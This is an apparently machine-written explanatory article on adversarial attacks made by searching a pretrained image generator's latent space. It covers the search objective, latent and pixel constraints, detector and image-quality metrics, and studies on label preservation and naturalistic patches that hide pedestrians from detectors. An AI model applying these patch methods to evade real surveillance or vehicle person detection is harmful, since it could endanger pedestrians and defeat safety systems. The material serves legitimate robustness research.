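# Adversarial attacks made by searching the latent space of a pretrained image generator

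## How a latent-space attack works and how it is scored

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. In the textbook case from image recognition, an attacker changes the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people still see a panda, but the model outputs "gibbon". In a latent-space attack, the attacker searches the inputs of an image generator instead of editing pixels directly. The generator is a trained network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The attacker looks for a latent code whose picture looks ordinary but makes the recognition model fail. The generator does not change during the attack.

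Researchers run such attacks to measure how robust vision models are. Attacks on raw pixels often produce noise or garish patterns that people notice. A generator has learned from real pictures, so most of its images resemble them. Experiments are needed to show how realistic the images stay during a search for failures, and how much that realism weakens the attack.

### Classifiers, detectors and patches

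A classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. An object detector also locates objects by outputting rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label and a confidence. YOLOv2, an early target of patch attacks, lays a coarse grid over the image and predicts five boxes per cell. Each box has an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class, as Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé explain in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). The software multiplies objectness by class score to get the confidence, drops boxes below a threshold and removes near-duplicates. YOLO detectors predict boxes and class scores in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions and then classify them.

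To hide a person, an attacker has to lower the score of every box on that person below the threshold. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, call this a hiding attack and distinguish it from an appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that is not there. Most latent-space attacks on detectors have tried to hide pedestrians.

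The older way to attack a model is to alter a whole digital image, changing each pixel's value by no more than a small amount. This works well when the altered file goes straight into the model, but such a faint change tends to fade when someone prints the picture and films it. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, list lost detail in printing, uneven light and the limits of the camera among the causes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and replaced one region of the image with pixels that could take any value. When they put the printed sticker on a table beside a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". They had optimised the patch over many scenes and positions, so it did not depend on what else was in view.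 Patches of this sort are conspicuous, so a naturalistic patch is designed to look like an ordinary picture while remaining printable.

### What the latent code is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator maps random noise to an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones (Song, Kushman and colleagues, *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, 2018). The attacker needs only the generator, whose input noise is called the latent code. Training usually draws this code from a standard normal distribution, so its entries are mostly small numbers around zero. BigGAN, the generator in several papers on adversarial patches, takes a code of 120 numbers. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) compares a code of about this length with a 256-by-256 colour patch, which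 has 196,608 pixel values to set.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture. The attacker uses the decoder as the generator and the encoder to find the code of a particular photograph, which a plain GAN does not provide.

Diffusion models learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise, and they generate an image by starting from noise and denoising it over many steps. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, denoises an autoencoder's compressed array and decodes only the final result. "Latent code" can therefore mean the initial noise or the final compressed image, and attackers have used both. To start from a given photograph, they can use DDIM inversion, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) define in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* as a deterministic procedure that maps a clean sample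 to its latent.

Any generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements. The images it can produce are called on-manifold. They are not necessarily realistic, because a generator will also decode a strange latent code into a strange picture.

### The search problem

Write *f* for the target model, *G* for the generator, *z* for the code and *t* for a random transformation such as a small rotation. The attacker then solves

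$$\min_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,L\big(f(t(G(z)))\big)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\in C.$$

*L* is the attack loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to failing. For a classifier, it can be the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. For a person detector, it is often the highest product of objectness and "person" score among the boxes. 𝔼 is the average over the transformations, and *C* is the set of codes the constraint allows. A patch must be placed in a scene before the detector can process it, so for patches the average also covers a collection of photographs.

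In each iteration of the search, the attacker decodes the current code, transforms the resulting image, runs the model on it and computes the loss. An attacker with access to the model's gradients (the white-box setting) backpropagates the loss through *f*, *t* and *G* to *z* to find which way to shift each number in the code. The attacker then shifts the code slightly and enforces the constraint. An attacker without gradients (the black-box setting) can estimate the direction from the model's outputs alone, or run the whole search on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, meaning that the finished image also works against the real target.

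### Three places for the limit

Any limit needs a measure of size, such as the infinity norm or the Euclidean norm. The infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, and the Euclidean norm is the ordinary length. For (2, −3, 6), the infinity norm is 6 and the Euclidean norm is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. For (6, 6, 6), the infinity norm is still 6, but the Euclidean norm is about 10.4. An infinity-norm limit therefore lets every entry reach the maximum at once, whereas under a Euclidean limit a larger entry leaves less room for the others.

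The attacker can keep the code inside a box around the origin by requiring |*zᵢ*| ≤ *τ* for every entry. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) did this in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* to make a dog picture that hides a person from a detector. They reset any entry outside the box to the nearest limit. They reasoned that codes near zero are the most likely under the normal distribution used in training, so the generator should be at its most realistic there. The box is meant to keep the picture looking like a dog, whichever dog it shows. The argument is weaker for large boxes. A standard normal number falls between −3 and 3 in 99.7% of draws, so a box with *τ* = 10 contains vast regions from which training never took a code.

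A limit can also keep the search in the neighbourhood of its starting code *z*⁰. Song and colleagues add a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\max\big(0,\;|z_k-z^{0}_{k}|-\epsilon\big),$$

where *d* is the length of the code. The penalty is zero while every entry stays within *ε* of its start and grows with any excess. Their stated purpose is variety: without the penalty, the search might end at the same image of each class every time. If the starting code belongs to a chosen photograph, the same limit has a different use, which is to keep the subject of that photograph and with it the correct label. It gives no guarantee of this, because equal steps in the code can produce very unequal changes in the picture.

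The remaining option is a pixel budget after decoding, |*G*(*z*)ᵢ − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for each pixel of an original photograph *x*. The budget is meant to keep the result so close to *x* that a viewer would take the two for the same image. It cannot be used for a patch generated from a random code, because such a patch has no original. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) change a photograph through a diffusion model's autoencoder and also enforce the budget with a penalty. They argue that clipping the pixels and encoding them again would not preserve the structure of the code. With a penalty, however, the search may exceed the budget wherever the gain in attack loss outweighs the penalty.

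### Transformations and smoothness

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the average over *t* and named it expectation over transformation (EOT). Adversarial images that work from one fixed view often fail after a slight turn or a change of light. In EOT, the attacker draws a new random set of such changes at each step of the search, averages the loss over them and follows the gradient of the average. Athalye and colleagues also measured the visible change on the transformed image, as the model would receive it, rather than on the untransformed one.

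They made adversarial versions of 1,000 images, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random transformations. For a 3D-printed turtle, they treated the rendering of the object as part of *t*. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs from varied angles as "rifle" and two as a turtle. Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, and a latent search under a tight constraint has little room for larger changes.

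Many patch papers add a second term to the attack loss, the total variation of the patch:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P)=\sum_{r,c}\Big[\big(P_{r,c}-P_{r+1,c}\big)^{2}+\big(P_{r,c}-P_{r,c+1}\big)^{2}\Big]^{1/2}.$$

Here *P* with subscripts *r* and *c* is the value of the pixel in row *r* and column *c*, and the sum compares each pixel with two of its neighbours. With values from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey patch scores zero and a black-and-white checkerboard scores about 1.41 per pixel. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for keeping the sum low: natural images change colour gradually, and a camera may fail to capture sharp differences between adjacent pixels. A smooth picture does not necessarily look natural, as the grey patch shows. In latent search the term only supplements the generator, and both Hu and colleagues and Lapid and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1.

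### Scoring a detector under attack

A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, usually with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. When "person" is the only class, AP and mAP are equal, and patch papers don't always distinguish the two terms. A lower value means a stronger attack.

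Attack success rate (ASR) has no single definition. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it for detectors as the share of true objects without a correct box. Guesmi and colleagues report a success rate of 93.46% where their mAP is 6.54%, so their figure is 100 minus mAP and also rises when the detector adds false boxes. Song and colleagues count an attack on a classifier as successful only if human labellers still see the intended class.

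AP and ASR can both overstate an attack's success. Cao and colleagues show images in which mAP has dropped almost to zero although the detector still boxes every person, so a car using it would still brake. The patch has split one good box into several poor ones, or shrunk it to the upper body, and none of the resulting boxes meets the 0.5 overlap threshold. Their alternative metric counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one. It is lenient in another respect, because it counts an image as a success if one person is hidden, even if the detector finds everyone else.

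Thys and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Guesmi and colleagues all treat the detector's own output on the clean images as the ground truth. The clean score is therefore 100% by construction, and a score of 100% under attack means that the patch had no effect. This score measures how much the patch changes the detector's behaviour, and it leaves out anyone the detector missed in the clean images. Not every paper follows this convention. Lapid and colleagues report a no-attack AP that ranges from 72.4% to 100% across five detectors.

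Even a patch with no adversarial content lowers the score, probably because any patch covers part of the person. When Hu and colleagues pasted a plain grey patch on the pedestrians, mAP on six detectors ranged from 61.54% to 74.17%; with plain white, it ranged from 59.66% to 74.93%. Thys and colleagues found a milder effect with random noise, which lowered recall from 100% to 87.14%, while their best adversarial patch lowered it to 26.46%. A plain grey patch is therefore the fair baseline. On the detector YOLOv4-tiny, grey alone lowers mAP to 64.74%, so if an adversarial patch lowers it to 40%, only about 25 points of the 60-point drop are beyond what plain grey achieves.

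### Scoring the picture

Human votes are the most direct check on appearance, but studies ask people different questions. Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label what each image shows and took the majority answer, which matched the true label for 99.6% of ordinary handwritten digits. A search that starts from a random code needs this check because there is no original photograph to supply the label. Hu and colleagues asked 24 people to vote for the patches that look natural, and Lapid and colleagues had 40 people rate naturalness from 1 to 7. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether an image was original or modified, and they judged clean images to be original in 91.5% of trials. Everyone may recognise a picture as a dog and still see that it has been altered, so the answers to these questions are not interchangeable.

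Automatic measures are cheaper than human ratings. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel on a logarithmic scale in decibels, and a higher value means the images are closer. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.1 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.01 gives 40 dB. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their internal activations, using weights fitted to human judgements. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a lower value means the images are closer. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two output vectors from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The two vectors can come from an image and a caption or from two images.

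PSNR and LPIPS compare an image with an original, so they can be used for attacks that alter a photograph but not for patches that start from a random latent code. CLIP similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a dog" does not require an original, but a high value shows only that CLIP associates the image with the caption.

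## Early experiments: does a small latent change keep the true label?

An invisible change to the pixels of a labelled photograph leaves its true label intact, but a small change to a latent code may not. The generator may decode the new code into a different digit or face, and a classifier that reports the new digit is then right. The first researchers to attack classifiers by latent search therefore needed a way to establish what each generated picture shows. Some paid people to look at the pictures, others trained a separate generator for each class, and one pair built a dataset in which a program can compute the true label.

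### A random start and a three-term objective

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator takes a class label *y* along with the code. With the label fixed at "3", different codes give different 3s. During GAN training, a third network, the auxiliary classifier, learns to predict the labels of real and generated images. Its loss pushes the generator towards images that match the requested label. The attacker can therefore request a 3 and presume the image shows one.

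They call the result an unrestricted adversarial example, and define it as any realistic image to which the target model gives a different label from the one a person would give. No original photograph enters the definition, so ordinary adversarial examples, made by small pixel changes, are a special case. To find one, the attacker draws a random code *z*⁰, picks a source class *yₛ* (what the picture should show) and a target class *yₜ* (what the model should output), and minimises

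$$-\log f\big(y_t\mid G(z,y_s)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\max\big(0,\,|z_k-z^0_k|-\epsilon\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c\big(y_s\mid G(z,y_s)\big).$$

The first term falls as the target model *f* becomes more confident in the wrong class. It is about 4.6 when *f* gives that class a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The middle term penalizes distance from the starting code. The last term is small when the auxiliary classifier *c* still predicts the source class.

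The weights set how strong the penalty is. With *λ*₁ = 100, moving every entry 0.05 past the limit adds a penalty of 5, more than the search gains by raising the wrong class's probability from 0.01 to 0.9. But the penalty averages over entries, so in a code of 100 numbers, moving one entry a full unit past the limit adds only 1. The search can therefore still take a long step in a single direction.

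Song and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and celebrity faces labeled male or female (CelebA). They chose these tasks because crowd workers can label the images easily. The limit *ε* was 0.1 for the handwritten digits, 0.01 for the house numbers, and 0.001 or 0.1 for the faces, depending on the direction of the attack. These limits are small compared with typical entries of the code, which are around 1 in size, because the search was meant to stay close to its starting point. If the search failed within a fixed number of steps, the program drew a new starting code and tried again.

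Because of these restarts, every finished image fools the target model. The success rate is therefore the share of finished images that people still assign to the source class. It does not reflect how many starting codes the search tried.

### Results against defended classifiers

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no change to a given image within a stated pixel budget can alter the classifier's output. Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers with guarantees for a budget of 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The guarantees cap the success rate of any attack within that budget at 5.8% for the stronger classifier and 35.0% for the weaker one. The latent search reached success rates of 88.8% and 86.6%, respectively. Both guarantees still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing images, and the search generated its images from scratch.

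The digit 1 fell well below the averages. When the generator was supposed to draw a 1, people saw a 1 in only 57.3% of the images made against the stronger defence and 48.3% of those made against the weaker one. For the other nine digits, the figure was between 80.8% and 96.8%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so the search may have been unable to fool the model without turning the stroke into something else.

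The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on attacked images generated during training. For comparison, they report results for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in pixel space and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the pixel budget.

| Adversarially trained classifier | PGD success | Latent search | Latent search plus pixel noise |
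|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows that the classifiers resisted the kind of attack they had trained on. The eightfold difference between PGD and latent search on MNIST does not mean that latent search is eight times as strong, because PGD could make only small changes to a real image and latent search had no such limit. The last column reports a hybrid attack that also optimises noise added to the generated image. This noise changes each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

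Pixel attacks can also defeat a certified classifier if the budget is large enough. Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 0.31 for the weaker certified defence and 0.2 for the stronger one, where PGD succeeded about as often as the latent search. Crowd workers then saw an adversarial image next to a real one and were asked which was artificial. They correctly identified the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the latent-search images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The latent-search images were therefore harder to spot than the PGD images, but workers still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

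The attacks transferred weakly to other classifiers. The team took images made against the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those whose labels people had confirmed, and tested other classifiers on them. An ordinary ResNet, a common type of image classifier, still classified 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 99.3% of normal digits. The weaker certified classifier had the largest drop, from 95.8% to 77.1%. When the attack also added pixel noise, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy fell to 73.8%, so most of the transfer to that model came from the noise rather than the latent search.

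### Why a second classifier cannot settle the label

The auxiliary classifier, *c*, is supposed to keep the image in its class. Song and colleagues hypothesise that its mistakes are relatively uncorrelated with those of the target model, *f*. For a randomly chosen image, *c*'s label would then be good evidence of the true class. If *c* classifies the image as a 3, *f* classifies it as an 8, and *c* is usually right, the image is probably a 3.

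However, the search looks for codes on which the two networks disagree in exactly this way, rather than choosing images at random. They can disagree because the picture still shows a 3 and *f* is wrong, or because it has turned into an 8, so *f* is right and *c* is wrong. Both cases give the same low loss. The objective favours the first only through the short distance from the starting code and whatever the generator learned about 3s.

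Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, object that an image may look unrealistic to people even when the auxiliary classifier labels it correctly, so the method needs human evaluation. The objection has a precedent in "fooling images", which are meaningless to people but which classifiers assign to a familiar class with high confidence. The attack in *AT-GAN* retrains the generator instead of searching its latent codes.

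The human votes support this. Although the auxiliary term had a weight of 100 on SVHN and CelebA, the majority did not see the source class in 15.8% of the house numbers and 8.9% of the faces. On MNIST the weight was zero, so the label depended only on the conditional generator and the distance penalty. The failures with the digit 1 are therefore not evidence against the auxiliary classifier. The majority votes also leave out some doubt, because all five workers agreed on only about half of the images.

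Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why most labels should survive anyway. Take a random linear map with *m* inputs, *n* outputs and independent weights no larger than *K*, and let each input move by at most *ε*. With probability 1 − *δ*, the average change per output is at most

$$\epsilon K\left(m+4\sqrt{\frac{m^{2}\ln 2+m\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The bound falls with fewer inputs and more outputs, so it is lower for a generator than for a classifier. At *δ* = 0.05, it is about 112*εK* for a generator with 100 inputs and 784 output pixels, and about 1,612*εK* for a classifier with 784 input pixels and 10 outputs. So when a small step in the latent code makes the classifier's prediction differ from the requested class, the error is more likely to come from the classifier than from the generator.

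The paper presents this as a plausibility argument that rests on strong assumptions. Training makes the weights of a network depend on one another, and neither network is linear. A small average change in the pixels can also change what a picture shows, as when a few pixels close the gap in a handwritten 6.

### Starting from a labelled image

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) started with labeled real images and used an encoder to get their latent codes. They wanted to know whether a classifier has to give up accuracy to gain robustness, as other researchers had argued. They thought the answer depended on whether adversarial examples still look like possible data.

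They first measured how far ordinary pixel attacks move images off the manifold by looking for the nearest point on the manifold to each attacked image. On a synthetic dataset of printed letters, where the manifold is known exactly, that point was almost always the original, unaltered letter, so the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. This happens because, after successful training, the loss is low and nearly flat across realistic images, so the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, points away from them.

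They then defined the alternative. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability, under the true data distribution, that image *x* belongs to class *y*. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image *x* with label *y* is an altered version *x̃* such that

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every } y'\neq y.$$

The first condition is that the classifier no longer outputs *y*, and the second is that *y* remains the most probable true label. The second is needed because changing an input can also change its true label. Suppose every member of one class is the number 0 and every member of another is 0.1. An attacker who adds 0.1 to a member of the first class changes the classifier's output, but also produces a member of the second class, so the classifier has made no mistake.

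Nobody can evaluate *p* for photographs, so the attack enforces the definition indirectly. It encodes the image as *z* and solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\;L_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}_y(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3,$$

where *L*₍cls₎ is the classifier's own loss and dec with subscript *y* is a decoder trained only on images of class *y*. A decoder that has seen nothing but 5s should produce nothing but 5s. For the learned decoders, whose codes had ten entries, the search also kept each entry of *z* + *ζ* between −2 and 2, the same kind of box around the origin that Hu and colleagues later used for their dog picture. The attack thus has two latent bounds, one on the change and one on the code itself.

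### A known manifold and a learned one

A learned decoder only approximates the data, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, with an exact decoder. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. The program is differentiable, so gradients can pass through it to the transformation settings, which serve as the latent code. A latent attack on FONTS changes only these settings, so it can alter the letter's position or shape but not which letter it is.

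For EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, they had to learn the decoders, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN (a variational autoencoder with a discriminator added) for each class. The resulting attacks changed the boldness of a stroke or removed the tail of an 8, while pixel attacks on the same images added what looked like random noise. Some results, such as a misshapen A, were not convincing characters. On CelebA faces, most latent attacks looked unrealistic because the decoders were not good enough. On all the datasets, latent attacks were much harder to find than pixel attacks.

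The main experiment varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. More data lowered both the test error and the success rate of latent attacks. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, except on adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on new data from the same source as the training data. Such an image could have appeared in the test set, but the attacker finds it by searching.

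The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, where the decoders' images were further from real mistakes. Test error is the share of random images that a classifier gets wrong, whereas a latent attack looks for any mistake within reach of a given image, so a classifier can have a low test error and still have a mistake near most of its inputs. The experiment supports the claim that both measures concern the same kind of mistake and improve together, not that they are equal.

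If latent attacks find generalisation errors, training on the resulting images should improve accuracy. It did on FONTS, especially with little training data. The gain was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and it mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST.

In a control experiment, Stutz and colleagues replaced the class-specific decoders with a single VAE-GAN for all classes, and cut the bound on the latent change from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate. Some of the attacked characters still became characters of another class. Training on the attacked characters gave slightly lower test accuracy than normal training, because some of them now had the wrong label. In that experiment a small latent bound was not enough to preserve the label, and the class-specific decoders had done much to preserve it before.

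Later theory supports Stutz and colleagues in the broader dispute about accuracy and robustness. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) study two simple models in which a matrix *W* stretches a short code into a long data vector. They prove that if the smallest nonzero singular value of *W* (the least it stretches any direction of the code) grows fast enough with the length of the data vector, the error of the most accurate classifier under attack approaches the lowest possible. Intuitively, a small change to the data then corresponds to a tiny change in the code. Their attacker changes the data vector, not the code, so the theorem is not evidence about whether latent attacks keep the true label.

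### Labels that a program can recompute

In theory, using a separate decoder for each class makes label changes impossible, but real classes overlap. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 can be indistinguishable. They argue that Stutz and colleagues removed the true boundary between classes from the latent space by giving each class its own manifold, and so could not tell whether an attacked image was obvious or borderline.

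The Squiggles dataset was created to test whether a small latent change keeps the true label. Each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, a latent code of 1,200 numbers sets the amplitudes, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves, whose sum traces the curve. Both classes share this latent space. A geometry program checks 100 points along the curve for a crossing, so it can recompute the true label after any change to the latent code.

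Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet on 66 million different curves, and it classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. They then used PGD to attack the latent code under nine Euclidean limits, each twice the last, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The attack was most effective at a limit of 0.075, where it lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. It was less effective at larger limits because the true label changed for more of the curves, and many moved so far past the boundary that they were easy to classify again. An experimenter who made the usual assumption that the label stays fixed would have counted many of these correct answers as successful attacks.

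A pixel attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, cut the same network's accuracy to 12.86%. No latent limit reduced accuracy nearly as much, although the sizes of the two limits are not comparable because they apply to different spaces. Training the network on images with added random noise raised its accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84%. The researchers take this as evidence that the pixel attack had worked by moving images off the manifold.

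They also estimated how hard each curve is to classify by searching for the smallest latent change that flips its true label. The search can miss a smaller change, so the estimate is an upper bound on the distance to the true label boundary. About 6% of ordinary curves lay within 0.01875 of that boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. The successful latent attacks fell in between. Many of them also look ambiguous to people, which is why the title calls such errors excusable. A few were clear cases that the network still got wrong.

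These results conflict less with those of Stutz and colleagues than the criticism suggests. Stutz and colleagues found that latent attacks became rarer as they added training data, and Kindermans and Staats used a training set more than 1,600 times as large as the largest of theirs. When Kindermans and Staats trained their network on about 33,000 curves, it reached just 89.35% accuracy without any attack. For most image tasks nobody has 66 million perfectly labelled examples, and Kindermans and Staats do not expect their near-perfect classifier to carry over to such tasks, though the warning about labels still applies.

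### What a distance between codes can mean

Researchers can also turn the attack into a measurement, by finding the smallest latent change that makes a classifier fail and treating its length as a robustness score. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, give the Euclidean length a justification in terms of probability. Suppose codes come from a standard normal distribution, and disturb a code *z* with random normal noise *δ* of strength *s*:

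$$z'=\frac{z+s\,\delta}{\sqrt{1+s^{2}}}.$$

Without the denominator, each entry would have a variance of 1 + *s*², and repeated disturbance would push the codes outwards into regions from which training never drew. With it, the variance stays at 1, and a disturbed code is as typical as a fresh one. The formula first shrinks *z* towards the origin, by 10.6% when *s* = 0.5 and by 29.3% when *s* = 1, and then adds a random change Δ. The logarithm of the probability density of Δ is

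$$\text{constant}-\frac{1+s^{2}}{2s^{2}}\,\|\Delta\|^{2}.$$

Under this noise, two changes of equal Euclidean length are equally likely, and a shorter change is more likely than a longer one. A limit on Euclidean length therefore excludes all changes below a certain likelihood. To compare generators with codes of different lengths, Buzhinsky and colleagues divide ‖Δ‖ by the square root of the number of entries in the code. A scaled length of 0.1 then means that a typical entry, whose size is about 1, has moved by 0.1.

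They scored five classifiers on each of three datasets. On faces, a classifier trained on images with visible noise withstood pixel changes about 3.5 times as large as one with ordinary training did (a scaled length of 0.0143, against 0.0041). In latent space, with *s* = 0.5, the two were almost equally robust, with the ordinary classifier scoring 0.0972 and the noise-trained one 0.0957. Across the face and scene classifiers, latent robustness rose with accuracy on unmodified images and showed no positive association with pixel robustness. That fits the view that latent failures are generalisation errors, though the sample was only ten small classifiers.

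This likelihood applies to the code, under a chosen noise model, and not to the image. On the faces with *s* = 0.5, about half of the smallest successful changes produced visible artefacts, even though the altered codes were more probable than the originals. Stronger shrinkage gave better pictures. On MNIST, the search needed such large changes that it reached parts of the latent space on which the generator had never been trained. The face generator was trained on codes of one fixed length rather than on normal draws, so even the probabilities were approximate. The true label in these scores comes from class-specific generators, which have the same weakness here as in the work of Stutz and colleagues.

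Nor does latent length determine how much the picture changes. For a small step *ζ*,

$$G(z+\zeta)-G(z)\approx J(z)\,\zeta,$$

where the matrix *J*(*z*) records how strongly each pixel responds to each entry of the code. Some directions in the code affect many pixels and others affect almost none, and *J* itself varies from one code to another. Buzhinsky and colleagues saw the effect in their data: the smallest latent changes that fooled the noise-trained classifiers were no longer than those that fooled the others, but they altered the image more.

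Even if equal latent steps always changed the pixels by the same amount, a small step could still change the true label. If the two ends of a squiggle almost touch, an arbitrarily small step in the latent code can make them cross, which reverses the correct label, while a much longer step that only widens a loop elsewhere leaves it unchanged. Latent distance can be used to rank changes by their probability under the noise model, but it can't guarantee that the label is preserved unless we also know the distance to the true class boundary, which nobody knows outside synthetic data.

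### Does a better generator solve the problem?

The generators of 2018 produced small and often flawed images, which may explain some of the lost labels. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with StyleGAN, which generates detailed, high-resolution images. In StyleGAN, a small network first converts the latent code into style values, which control the image at each layer. Early layers control coarse features, such as the camera angle in a bedroom picture, and late layers control colours and materials. Separate noise inputs add fine random detail.

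The attack leaves the original code alone and changes the style values, the noise, or both. At each step it moves every style value *u* by a fixed amount towards the class that the classifier considers least likely, *y*₋:

$$u\leftarrow u-0.004\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_u L_{\mathrm{cls}}(f(G(u,\text{noise})),\,y_-)\big).$$

The attack stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. The small steps and early stop limit how far the latent values move, although the attack sets no explicit bound. On LSUN, a large collection of scene and object photographs, a style attack took 6.8 steps on average, so no style value moved by more than about 0.03 in a typical run. The attack usually starts from a random generated picture, but it can also start from a photograph once an optimiser has found style and noise values that reproduce the photograph.

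Poursaeed and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 4,800 attacked images of cars, cats and ten types of scene, with "Other" as an option. The majority label matched the intended one for 99.2% of the images overall, 99.7% when the attack changed the noise and 98.7% when it changed the style. Song and colleagues reported comparable figures of between 84% and 92%. In a second study by Poursaeed and colleagues, workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unmodified images to be real photographs. This fell slightly, to 74.3% after noise attacks and 70.8% after style attacks.

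This is good evidence that latent attacks can keep the label, but the better generator may not be the only reason. The changes were very small, and the search stopped at the first misclassification. The classes also look very different from each other. Some digits differ by only one stroke, but a bedroom has to change a lot before anyone takes it for a church.

It is harder to judge whether attacks on faces kept the true label. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a classifier that labels high-resolution CelebA portraits as male or female. They note that some attacks altered gendered features, making some women's faces more masculine and removing some men's beards. The people remained recognisable, but the classifier may have been responding correctly to these changes. The labelling study covered only LSUN, so there are no human votes on the faces to check this against.

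The LSUN images also defeated randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% after noise attacks and 21.7% after style attacks, even though the attacker had optimised the images against a different network. As with the certified digit classifiers, the guarantee covers only small pixel changes, and these images differ from their starting points by more than the guarantee allows.

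Ordinary retraining worked better. Poursaeed and colleagues added 100,000 attacked images to 400,000 clean ones and retrained the scene classifier. Accuracy on new attacked images rose from zero to 81.2% for noise attacks and 76.9% for style attacks. Accuracy on clean images only fell from 87.7% to 87.6%, whereas training on pixel attacks usually lowers it more. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacked images being on-manifold. Correct labels must have helped too, because accuracy went down when Stutz and colleagues trained on latent attacks that sometimes changed the true class.

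## A dog picture that hides a person from a detector

Attacks on person detectors mostly avoid the problem of preserving labels. If an attacker pastes a generated picture on someone's chest, the correct output is still "person" whatever the picture shows, so the generator only has to keep the patch looking ordinary. Hu and colleagues presented such an attack at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, and several later papers on naturalistic patches use it as a baseline.

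### The search loop

Hu and colleagues used BigGAN for most of their experiments. It draws 128-by-128-pixel pictures of the thousand kinds of object in the ImageNet photo collection, and takes a class and a latent code as input. They fixed the class to "dog" and let the search change only the 120 numbers of the code. Dogs are among the easy classes for BigGAN, according to the paper that introduced it, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan's *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*.

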